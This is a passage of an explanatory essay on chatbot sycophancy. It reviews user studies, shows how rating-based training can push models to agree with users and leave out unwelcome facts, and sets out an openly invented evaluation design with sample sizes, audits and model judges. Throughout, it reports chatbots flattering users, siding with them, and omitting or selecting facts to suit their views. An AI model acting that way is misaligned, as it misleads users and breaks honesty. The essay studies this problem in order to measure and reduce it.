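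Naveed and Fain then recruited 200 people, each of whom discussed three policy proposals with one of the personas. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants afterwards rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The objective persona averaged 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the baseline. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. After statistical adjustment, the trust gap between the objective persona and the baseline was 0.52 points (95% interval 0.25 to 0.78), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

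People gave lower ratings to the persona that was readiest to disagree with them. Their ratings of the baseline and the two sycophantic personas didn't differ significantly, although accuracy under pressure ranged from 59.6% down to 8.7% across those three.

Naveed and Fain note that the experiment doesn't show that people prefer inaccurate answers. The accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks, and nobody in the user study rated a chatbot that had just abandoned a correct answer. A chatbot can also agree with someone about whether a four-day week should be standard without misrepresenting anything.

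The study also didn't hold tone constant. The objective persona fell furthest behind on respect, even though it was instructed to be respectful. It may have written more bluntly than the others, or people may take disagreement as disrespect. If bluntness was the problem, a developer could fix it by changing the style but not the content.

The objective persona may have made people less confident of their opinions, an effect that a satisfaction questionnaire would not measure. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with this persona, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. Losing some confidence on a contested question is often an improvement, though it may not feel like one. The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the ratings, because the overall comparison of the four personas narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.056).

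The objective persona was also not more useful for every task. In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. Those who got feedback from the objective persona added about 15 words to a draft on average, compared with about 7 for the soft-sycophantic one, but their finished emails were no better. The tasks may have been too easy for frank criticism to make a difference.

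### When agreement passes for objectivity

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how people react when an AI adviser takes their side. In one, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post about a personal conflict. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and participants read an AI reply that either agreed with the forum or sided with the writer. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o.

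In both experiments, people rated responses from the chatbot that took their side 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also became more certain that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

Cheng and colleagues also measured something close to perceived honesty. Their scale of "moral trust" averages six judgements, including whether the chatbot is truthful, is genuine and has integrity. Participants rated the chatbot that agreed with them 6% higher on this scale in the imagined conflicts and 9% higher in the real ones. The scale also covers whether the chatbot is considerate and has goodwill, which may explain part of the difference. Still, researchers can't assume that readers will judge an answer's truthfulness independently of whether it agrees with them.

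The experiment with imagined conflicts also compared a friendly and a more machine-like version of each reply. The friendly style didn't affect how far people thought they were in the right. The estimates suggest that it raised moral trust when the reply disagreed with the reader but had no effect when the reply agreed. If so, a friendly tone could win back some of the trust a chatbot loses by disagreeing, without changing what the chatbot says.

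Participants wrote a few sentences about their impression of the chatbot. Some praised it for being unbiased, in 7% of the comments on sycophantic chatbots and 8% of those on non-sycophantic ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. This was an exploratory analysis in which GPT-4o sorted the comments, and more than nine in ten didn't mention objectivity. The comments show that some people mistake agreement for an impartial assessment, but not how many would have done so if Cheng and colleagues had asked about objectivity.

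Another weakness of the comparison is that, in the experiment with real conflicts, the non-sycophantic chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Both chatbots' verdicts were therefore fixed before users described their conflicts, and neither chatbot gave an honest assessment. The results show that ratings rise with agreement, but not that people prefer flattery to honest advice. Showing that would have required a chatbot that weighed each case and sometimes told people they were right.

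Bo and colleagues came closer to this by using two chatbots that behaved alike, except that one confirmed students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. Each of the 24 students used both. Afterwards, 12 saw no difference between the chatbots, and another five noticed only differences in features such as formatting, tone or depth of explanation. The students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness and reliability didn't differ significantly. But their scores on a quiz that took account of their confidence improved significantly only after they used the chatbot that corrected misconceptions.

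Some students blamed themselves for the difference. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. A user who thinks this way has no reason to rate the chatbot lower, even if it served them badly.

The study had only 24 students, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in ratings, and it doesn't prove that the students found the chatbots equally reliable. The contrast with their quiz results is still worrying, because the same sample was large enough to show a difference in what they learned.

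### Accurate evidence that suits the user

Sycophancy doesn't require any false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats it as a bias in which data people see. In its mathematical model, an honest source draws examples from the distribution

p(d | true process)

where d is a piece of data. A sycophantic source draws them from

p(d | h\*)

where h\* is the user's own hypothesis. The user then updates her beliefs correctly, but on the assumption that the examples are representative.

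An invented sweetener shows how far this can lead. Suppose that if it were harmful, 80% of studies would link it to cancer, and if it were harmless, 30% would, through chance and confounding. It is in fact harmless. A reader suspects harm but starts by giving the two possibilities equal odds, and a chatbot describes ten studies to her. If k of them report a link, her odds in favour of harm become

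(0.8 / 0.3)^k × (0.2 / 0.7)^(10 − k)

A representative sample typically includes three studies that report a link, which lowers the user's belief in harm to about 0.3%. A chatbot that picks studies to match her suspicion would typically show her eight such studies, which raises her belief to 99.5%. In both cases, the studies are real and she reasons correctly from what she sees. She may well rate the selective answer highly, because it has no error for her to complain about and makes her more certain.

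The paper also reports an experiment in which people tried to work out a rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. The researchers found no detectable difference between the effects of an unmodified GPT chatbot and one told to supply confirming examples. People who saw random examples that fitted the true rule had to deal with numbers that contradicted their guesses, while people who used the sycophantic chatbots did not.

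Something similar may happen in political conversations. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which talking to a sycophantic chatbot about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. A researcher who measured only judged understanding would see the greater certainty as success.

### When ratings become the training target

A rating that is slightly wrong on average may do little harm in a survey. It can do more harm when a developer uses it to train a model, because training repeatedly moves the model towards whatever raises the rating.

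Consider whether a chatbot should mention JECFA's daily limit to people who are worried about aspartame. Suppose a share n of raters would notice if the limit were missing, and including it raises their rating by g. Another share, a, finds the limit unwelcome, and including it lowers their rating by l. The average rating rises only if

n × g > a × l

If including the limit raises the rating by 0.3 for the 20% of raters who would notice if it were missing, and lowers it by 0.1 for the 70% who dislike the information, the average rating falls by 0.01 (a gain of 0.06 minus a loss of 0.07). Training on these ratings would therefore tend to remove the limit, even though no rater asked for a misleading answer and most would hardly care either way.

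One possible remedy is for the developer to tell raters what an answer omits before they rate it. More raters then know about the omission, so n rises. If n reaches 40%, the left side of the same formula becomes 0.12, and including the limit raises the average rating, even though the raters' tastes haven't changed.

There is evidence that people's choices can push models towards agreeing with users. Naveed and Fain cite work by Sharma and colleagues showing that people sometimes favour answers that agree with them even when those answers are no more truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too sycophantic. According to Bo and colleagues, OpenAI blamed a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that had weakened the main one.

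But OpenAI also said that the main signal "had been holding sycophancy in check". If that is right, not every training signal favours sycophancy, and how sycophantic a model becomes depends heavily on how much weight the developer gives users' reactions relative to other measures.

Withdrawing the update did not end the problem. Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, on 2,000 posts in which the Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The forum's verdicts reflect its members' norms and aren't always right, but they are unlikely to be wrong half the time.

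GPT-5.4-mini was still sycophantic in Naveed and Fain's tests a year later. On three sets of two-choice opinion questions, the baseline chose the user's answer 72 to 80% of the time, whereas a model that ignored the user's opinion would do so about half the time. It also gave more positive feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems when the user said "I really like" the work. This happened in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 65.2% for the objective persona.

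These results show that sycophancy has persisted, but not that ratings caused it. A model could also learn sycophancy from its training text, since people often agree with each other out of politeness. To find out how much the ratings contribute, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them and test both for sycophancy.

A developer can reduce the problem without retraining the model. Instructing it to adopt the objective persona raised accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points. But user satisfaction fell from 4.41 to 3.76, so a developer who judged the change by satisfaction would probably have reversed it. Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that if people return to a chatbot that flatters them, the company that runs it has little commercial reason to stop the flattery.

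### Recognising sycophancy from the outside

People can notice sycophancy. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed eight statements for measuring it in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. Three cover uncritical agreement (such as whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions), three obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery), and two excitement.

In two of their studies, 586 people read conversations in which a chatbot was instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. On the five-point scale, the flattering chatbot averaged 4.09 and 3.94 in the two studies, while the challenging one averaged 2.70 and 2.92. These differences are large, so readers can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about specific behaviour.

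However, the people who filled in the scale were reading somebody else's conversation, and it is easier to notice a chatbot flattering a stranger than flattering you. About half of the students who talked to Bo and colleagues described real chatbots that changed their answers to agree, yet most of them missed the same behaviour in the chatbot they had just used. Researchers could measure this difference by giving the scale to both the user and an outside reader of the same conversation.

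Readers' trust also depended on the kind of sycophancy. The correlations in the two studies were:

| | Correlation with trust | Correlation with perceived quality of information |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | −0.08 and 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.27 and −0.33 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.26 and 0.26 |

Readers tended to distrust a chatbot that grovelled, but uncritical agreement, the part of sycophancy that matters most for honesty, made no difference to how far they trusted it or how good they thought its information was. If these correlations reflect cause and effect, a developer could make a chatbot seem more trustworthy by cutting the compliments, even if it still agreed with everything.

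This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that agreement raises trust. Their participants judged a chatbot that sided with them, or with someone they were imagining themselves to be, while an outside reader doesn't get the benefit of being sided with.

A high score on the scale doesn't prove that an answer is dishonest, because the scale doesn't measure whether the user was right. If someone tells a chatbot that smoking causes lung cancer, an honest reply will support that view without questioning it. Researchers therefore need to use the scale on conversations where they know there was something to object to, or compare how the chatbot treats users with opposite opinions.

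Specific questions can reveal differences that general ones miss, even among users. In Bo and colleagues' study, students rated the chatbot that corrected them significantly higher for offering alternative ideas, but not for helpfulness. For a contested question, a researcher might ask, "Did the answer give you a reason to doubt your view?" The reader can answer that without judging the chatbot's motives.

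### Approval from both sides and false balance

Another defence of ratings is that it is harder to flatter people who disagree when they all have to approve of the same answer. Stray and colleagues therefore expect their rule of maximum equal approval to encourage accuracy, though they tested it only on disputes about values.

On factual disputes, the rule could reward false balance. Suppose one group accepts the evidence that human activity is warming the climate and another thinks human-caused warming is a hoax. In this invented example, an accurate answer gets 0.80 approval from the first group and 0.35 from the second, while an answer that presents the two views side by side gets 0.62 and 0.68. Neither answer beats the other with both groups, so both are on the Pareto frontier, and the rule picks the side-by-side answer because its gap is 0.06 instead of 0.45. That answer implies that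 the two views have similar support from the evidence, and a chatbot with access to the climate research has good reason to believe that they don't.

Some evidence suggests that people who reject mainstream views like this format. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Infobot that offered eight headlines about climate change and summarised the articles people chose. Four articles presented mainstream views and four opposed climate action, including two that alleged a secret plot. Participants read at least four summaries and then rated the chatbot.

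In the first study, Dubey and colleagues compared 84 people who scored high on a general measure of belief in conspiracies with 93 who scored low. The high scorers trusted the chatbot more, averaging 5.48 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.39 for the low scorers, though the researchers had expected the opposite. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in whether they thought humans had caused global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the high scorers much.

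A second study therefore selected people for their views on climate conspiracies in particular. The result was similar, with 5.54 for the 23 believers and 4.54 for the 35 others. Dubey and colleagues suggest that believers liked seeing views they think the mainstream media neglect.

All participants in these studies used the same balanced chatbot, so their scores can't show whether believers would have trusted a one-sided or source-aware one less. Believers may simply rate chatbots, or anything new, more highly. The instructions participants received beforehand also described news chatbots as presenting a balanced selection from a variety of sources, which may have encouraged them to see Infobot that way.

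High trust also didn't mean that believers read the opposing side carefully. People can value a chatbot for including both sides and still skim the side they reject. In the first study, believers spent significantly less time than the other group on three of the four mainstream articles and one of the articles against climate action.

In an interview for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026), Dubey warns that showing two views on climate change side by side risks creating a false equivalence, because the issue isn't genuinely contested among scientists. The feature that made people trust the chatbot could therefore make misinformation seem more respectable.

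Whether Infobot had that effect is unknown. Dubey and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that human activity had caused global warming, but don't report a comparison of their answers before and after using the chatbot. In a follow-up, researchers could ask people before and after they use it what percentage of climate scientists think that humans are causing global warming. If their estimates fell while their trust stayed high, the chatbot would have misled people who were satisfied with it.

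## A worked evaluation, from sample size to verdict

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot should give source-aware answers to contested questions. Its researchers first write down a prediction that the results could contradict: readers who have seen both kinds of answer will prefer the source-aware one, and fewer readers will hold a false belief after reading it than after reading the one-sided one. They also decide in advance which false belief counts for each question. Otherwise they could measure ten outcomes and report only the favorable ones. This study and its results are invented, but a real study could follow the same steps.

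### The protocol

The researchers choose 40 questions, half factual and half about values, and write all four versions of the two-by-two design for each question. They write each one-position version twice, once for each side, which makes six texts per question and 240 in all.

A few days before the study, participants say where they stand on each question, how strongly they feel about it, and what they think of chatbots. Anyone who is unsure says which way they lean. The researchers then give each person four questions, so that each question has equal numbers of readers from the two sides. Each reader gets one answer per question and a different version each time, in random order. The study then has five stages:

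1. **First rating.** After reading an answer, the reader says what she would advise a friend to do or think. She then rates how much she approves of the answer, how well she understands the question, and whether the answer is misleading.
2. **Test.** The answers disappear, and she takes a five-item test on each question.
3. **Disclosure.** The answers return, each with a neutral note on what it left out. The source-aware answers get a note too.
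4. **Second rating.** She says again whether each answer is misleading.
5. **Preference.** For each question, she sees a one-sided answer without context beside the source-aware one and chooses between them.

She finishes each stage for all four questions before starting the next, because someone who has just learned what the aspartame answer left out will look for gaps in the answer about gun control. She gives her preference last for the same reason, so it is an informed reader's choice. A developer who wants to know what people would choose without that information needs a separate group that skips the test and the disclosure.

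Another 160 people take the test and give their advice without reading any answers, to show what people already believe.

### How many readers

The preference question determines the sample size, because it has to detect the smallest difference. If readers had no preference, about 50% would choose the source-aware answer. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true figure of 55%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent judgements they need is

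n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, so detecting 52.5% would take about 3,140 judgements.

Four judgements from the same person aren't independent. Someone who finds hedged answers irritating may well choose the one-sided answer all four times. If the correlation between one reader's judgements is 0.2, the researchers have to multiply the sample by

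1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6

That gives about 1,250 judgements, from some 313 readers.

The assumed correlation of 0.2 is plausible. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), 532 people judged how far 18 claims could be generalised. Stable differences between people accounted for about 24% of the variation that the study's conditions didn't explain, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.24. Using that figure instead would increase the sample to about 337 readers. Choices between two answers may behave differently from ratings, so a pilot would be sensible.

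### Questions are a sample too

With 313 readers and only the aspartame question, the researchers would learn how people respond to a few texts about aspartame, but the developer wants to know about contested questions in general, including ones users haven't asked yet.

Psychologists made this mistake when studying the "risky shift", the apparent tendency of groups to take bigger risks than their members would alone. According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, almost all of this large body of research used one set of test materials, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

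In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) warn that researchers who average over their materials and analyse only the differences between people will get too many false positives. They cite a meta-analysis in one field where the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items for them to judge.

A mixed-effects model avoids this by treating both readers and questions as samples. For ratings, it could look like this:

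rating = average + version + reader + question + (version × question) + error

The version term is the effect the researchers want to measure. The reader term accounts for strict and generous raters, and the question term accounts for topics that get high ratings whatever the answer says. The version × question term allows the version to matter more on some questions than on others. If source-aware answers do well on sweeteners but badly on abortion, the estimate of the average effect becomes less certain. When readers choose between two answers, researchers can use a variant of the model for yes-or-no outcomes.

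The questions don't have to be a random draw from all possible questions. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that it is enough that the researchers could have chosen others. But the model can't correct for a badly chosen set. If all 40 questions are about food, the results apply at best to questions about food.

To see what this does to the sample size, suppose that the true preference for the source-aware answer averages 55% but varies between questions, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points (an invented figure). The standard error of the average, in percentage points, is then roughly

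√(4,000 / judgements + 64 / questions)

More readers shrink only the first term. The chance of detecting the preference is approximately:

| Questions | Readers | Chance of detecting a 55% preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 313 | 36% |
| 10 | Unlimited | 51% |
| 40 | 313 | 63% |
| 40 | 640 | 80% |
| 80 | 420 | 80% |

With ten questions, even a million readers would give the study only about an even chance of success. Using 80 questions instead of 40 would reduce the number of readers needed from 640 to 420, but it would raise the number of texts to write and check from 240 to 480, so the researchers choose 40 questions. Judd and colleagues similarly recommend dividing a larger set of materials among different groups when each response takes participants a lot of effort.

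The researchers also have to allow for people who don't pay attention. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) excluded anyone who failed at least two of three attention checks, which removed 19 of the 367 participants in their second experiment. At that rate, recruiting about 675 people would leave 640.

### The audit

Readers can't tell the researchers whether an answer is accurate or complete. For accuracy, two people independently check each claim in the 240 texts against its original source. For completeness, experts on each question list the facts that a good answer must include. They do this before anyone has seen the answers, because otherwise they might overlook facts that the answers omit.

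*Beyond Omission* (Roy, 2026) used a similar procedure to compare chatbot responses in English and Bengali. Each of the 157 tasks had a list of required pieces of information, written before any model responded. Roy called a piece critical if leaving it out of an otherwise adequate response would create a real safety risk, defeat the task, make a key decision impossible, or seriously distort the conclusion.

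Distorting the conclusion is the most useful criterion for contested questions. For aspartame, the experts might list four facts:

- Three studies found more liver cancer among people who drank artificially sweetened beverages.
- Neither panel could rule out chance, bias or confounding as the reason.
- JECFA kept its daily limit, which most people would need many cans to exceed.
- IARC's classes grade the strength of the evidence and not the size of the risk.

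The first fact is included to catch answers that argue for aspartame's safety. For questions about values, the experts can list each side's main arguments and the factual claims those arguments depend on. The experts should come from both sides if possible, and the list should keep only items that at least two of them named.

A fact can also be present but wrong, or too vague to help. Roy found almost no difference between Bengali and English in how often responses omitted critical information. But the Bengali responses covered less of it adequately, a gap that came entirely from two of the three models. When a user's files had strange new extensions, one model's Bengali response suggested removing any virus and restoring the system, which could destroy the evidence. A checker who counted only omissions would have missed the gap. The aspartame audit therefore needs separate codes for facts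 that are missing, facts that are wrong, and facts that are too vague, such as "there is a safe limit" without the amount.

### Model judges and human annotators

Language models are bad at judging whether an answer leaves out anything important, but researchers will be tempted to use them for this because checking 240 answers against a list is tedious.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested model judges on notes summarizing medical consultations. They removed one fact from an accurate note, or added or altered something, then checked whether the judge scored the flawed note below the original. A judge that guessed would be right half the time. Across eight judge setups, accuracy ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. When the judges saw one note at a time, none of the eight setups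 reliably flagged incomplete notes more often than complete ones.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same weakness on a different task, in which models corrected lists of acceptable answers. Researchers had added wrong entries to the lists and deleted correct ones. Two of the three models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% and 15% of the deleted ones. The largest model restored 38% but also proposed more than five unsupported additions to each list that was already complete.

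Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves no text for the model to point to. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The best version caught 37% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. Unlike the eight earlier set-ups, it also had a budget for reasoning before it answered, so the results aren't quite comparable. Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions in draft messages to patients, though they did about equally badly on factual errors.

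In Roy's study, the model received a finished list and agreed with a human reviewer in 79 of 81 cases on whether a critical piece was missing. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Roy's measures agreement and the other measures the detection of planted gaps. But Roy's lists averaged fewer than five items, and people had reviewed them, so the model didn't have to work out what belonged there.

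Models and people may disagree about which omissions matter, even when they have the facts. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, rated 120 responses by hand and compared the ratings with those of GPT-4.1 Mini. The two sets of ratings agreed 82% of the time on whether a response was deceptive by omission. In about a dozen of the disagreements, the model flagged a missing fact that the user didn't need, whereas Luikham flagged an omission only if it would deceive the user. In nine others, the model missed an omission, mostly because the response also contained a fabrication and the model treated the two as mutually exclusive.

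*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports similar strictness in a model judge of legal answers. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, sometimes because a correct answer lacked detail, and the reverse happened in only 0.9%. So a model may miss serious gaps when researchers ask it an open question, and flag trivial ones when they give it every fact to check.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) notes that even careful human annotators differ over which missing details are important. Its model judges' labels matched each other and the researchers' own labels more closely after the models were shown how people had annotated other responses to the same prompt. A model could therefore check the 240 answers first, using the experts' list, their definition of a material omission, and some worked examples. People should still check a sample of its decisions, including cases where it found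 nothing missing, and settle the disputed ones.

### Why not simulate the readers

A developer could save even more money by using a language model to simulate the 640 readers, but Feroz and Kunst's experiments, like Hall's research on political slant, show why the results might be wrong. They took ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news outlet, and had a model replace emotive words with milder ones. Then 176 Republicans rated a mix of original and softened headlines. Softening the words had no detectable effect on how biased or trustworthy they found the headlines, whether they thought a headline "tells the whole story", or how open they were to its perspective.

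Feroz and Kunst also gave six models each participant's age, gender, race and attitudes and had them complete the same task. All six produced significant improvements on all four measures. On the "whole story" item, the softened wording raised the ratings of readers simulated by o3-mini by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, while real readers' ratings changed by −0.01.

In a second experiment, with 348 Republicans and Democrats, the model reframed the headlines more thoroughly. This time people responded, and the simulations got the direction of most effects right. For trustworthiness and openness, o3-mini's simulated effects were about the right size overall. But all six models overestimated how much the reframing reduced perceived bias, and three wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. The models also tended to predict the strongest effect among people with a strong political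 identity, when it was strongest among people who distrusted the media.

From simulated readers, the researchers could therefore have concluded that a useless change worked. Simulated readers may still help to find confusing questions before launch. The newest model in the comparison was GPT-5, and later models may simulate readers better, but a developer would need real readers to find out.

The second experiment also supports the case for an audit. Republicans rated the reframed headlines 0.15 points higher for telling the whole story, although the model had instructions not to add facts. It may not have followed them perfectly, since separate raters thought a factual claim had changed in 38% of their comparisons. Still, a friendlier framing can apparently make a text seem more complete.

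### Reading the results

The study's results below are invented. In the approval row, the first number is the average for the side that liked the answer more, and the second is the average for the other side.

| | One position | One position, with context | Several positions | Several positions, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (0 to 1) | 0.74 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
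| Called misleading at first | 24% | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| Called misleading after disclosure | 58% | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Correct test answers (out of 5) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Readers with the main false belief | 52% | 55% | 33% | 24% |
| Material facts missing (out of 4) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Among people who read no answer, 41% held the main false belief, and the average test score was 1.4. The audit found no false claims in any version.

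Readers liked the one-position answers if they already agreed with them. Adding source-credibility context made those answers more acceptable to opponents and less likely to seem misleading, but it didn't make them more complete. More than half of their readers held the false belief, a larger share than among people who read nothing. The answers with several positions left fewer people with the false belief than reading nothing did, and context reduced the share further, from 33% to 24%.

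The researchers shouldn't interpret the rise in the false belief from 52% to 55% as evidence that context made the one-position answers more misleading. Each figure comes from 640 readings, so the 3-point difference has a standard error of almost 3 points even before we allow for clustering.

Little of this showed in the first ratings. The version that the fewest readers called misleading (18%) was one of the two that misled readers most. Readers rated their own understanding about equally for all four versions, so the understanding gap was widest for the one-position answers.

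In the final stage, 57% chose the source-aware answer over the one-sided one. The 95% interval is about 53% to 61%, so the results support both parts of the claim. The preference is modest, though, since 43% chose the one-sided answer after learning what it had left out.

### From pattern to verdict

Averages over 40 questions can hide very different results for particular answers. The researchers therefore also look at how approval, beliefs and perceived misleadingness combine. With so few readers per answer, they use this to decide which answers to test again on more people. Five patterns are worth naming:

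| Pattern | Verdict | What a report may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and accurate | The answer served these readers well | Readers on both sides approved of the answer, and it left them better informed than people who hadn't read it |
| Liked but leaving false beliefs | The answer misled people, whatever its ratings | More readers held a named false belief than after a fuller answer, and most of them approved of the answer |
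| Disliked but informative | Keep the content and test a different presentation | Readers learned more from the answer but approved of it less |
| Called misleading only after disclosure | Readers had missed an omission that they consider important | Readers objected to the omission once they knew about it |
| Called misleading only by one side | Undecided until the audit | One side perceived the answer as misleading, and the audit did or did not find a reason |

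The source-aware answers come closest to being both liked and accurate. The report should list which facts the test covered, because readers may have false beliefs that nobody asked about. It also can't claim that the chatbot is honest, because the study didn't examine what evidence the chatbot had when it answered.

When readers like an answer but hold a false belief after reading it, the conclusion depends on the comparison group. If the false belief is more common than among people who read nothing, evaluators can conclude that the answer created or strengthened it. If it is more common only than among people who read the source-aware answer, they can conclude only that the answer left in place a false belief that a better answer would have corrected. Carlton's cigarette advertisement also left a false belief in place.

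**Disliked but informative.** Suppose the source-aware answer about aspartame gets only 0.50 approval from worried readers, but just 20% of them hold the false belief afterwards. This wouldn't show that people would rather be misled, because they may have disliked the tone, the acronyms, or being told they were wrong. The developer can make the answer warmer or plainer and test it again, provided the test scores don't fall. If approval stays low, the developer has to decide whether approval matters more than what readers learn, which more ratings won't settle.

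Without context, the share of readers who called the one-position answers misleading rose from 24% to 58% after the researchers told them what was missing. For the source-aware answers, it rose only from 21% to 25% after a similar note, so the disclosure itself can't explain most of the difference. But it would be wrong to report that 58% of readers had felt misled, because most of them hadn't until the disclosure. Showing that the omission misled anyone also requires the belief results, because a reader may be annoyed about a missing fact that would never have changed her mind.

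At the first rating, 36% of opponents called the one-position answers without context misleading, compared with 12% of supporters. The audit found that these answers lacked more than half of the material facts, so the opponents who called them misleading were right, and the report should say so even though most readers disagreed. If the two sides differed this much over an answer with no errors or material omissions, the hostile media effect would be a better explanation. On a question about values, the audit can check the facts and whether each side's main arguments are included, but it can't show how much weight those arguments deserve. In that case, the report should give both sides' ratings and leave the disagreement open.
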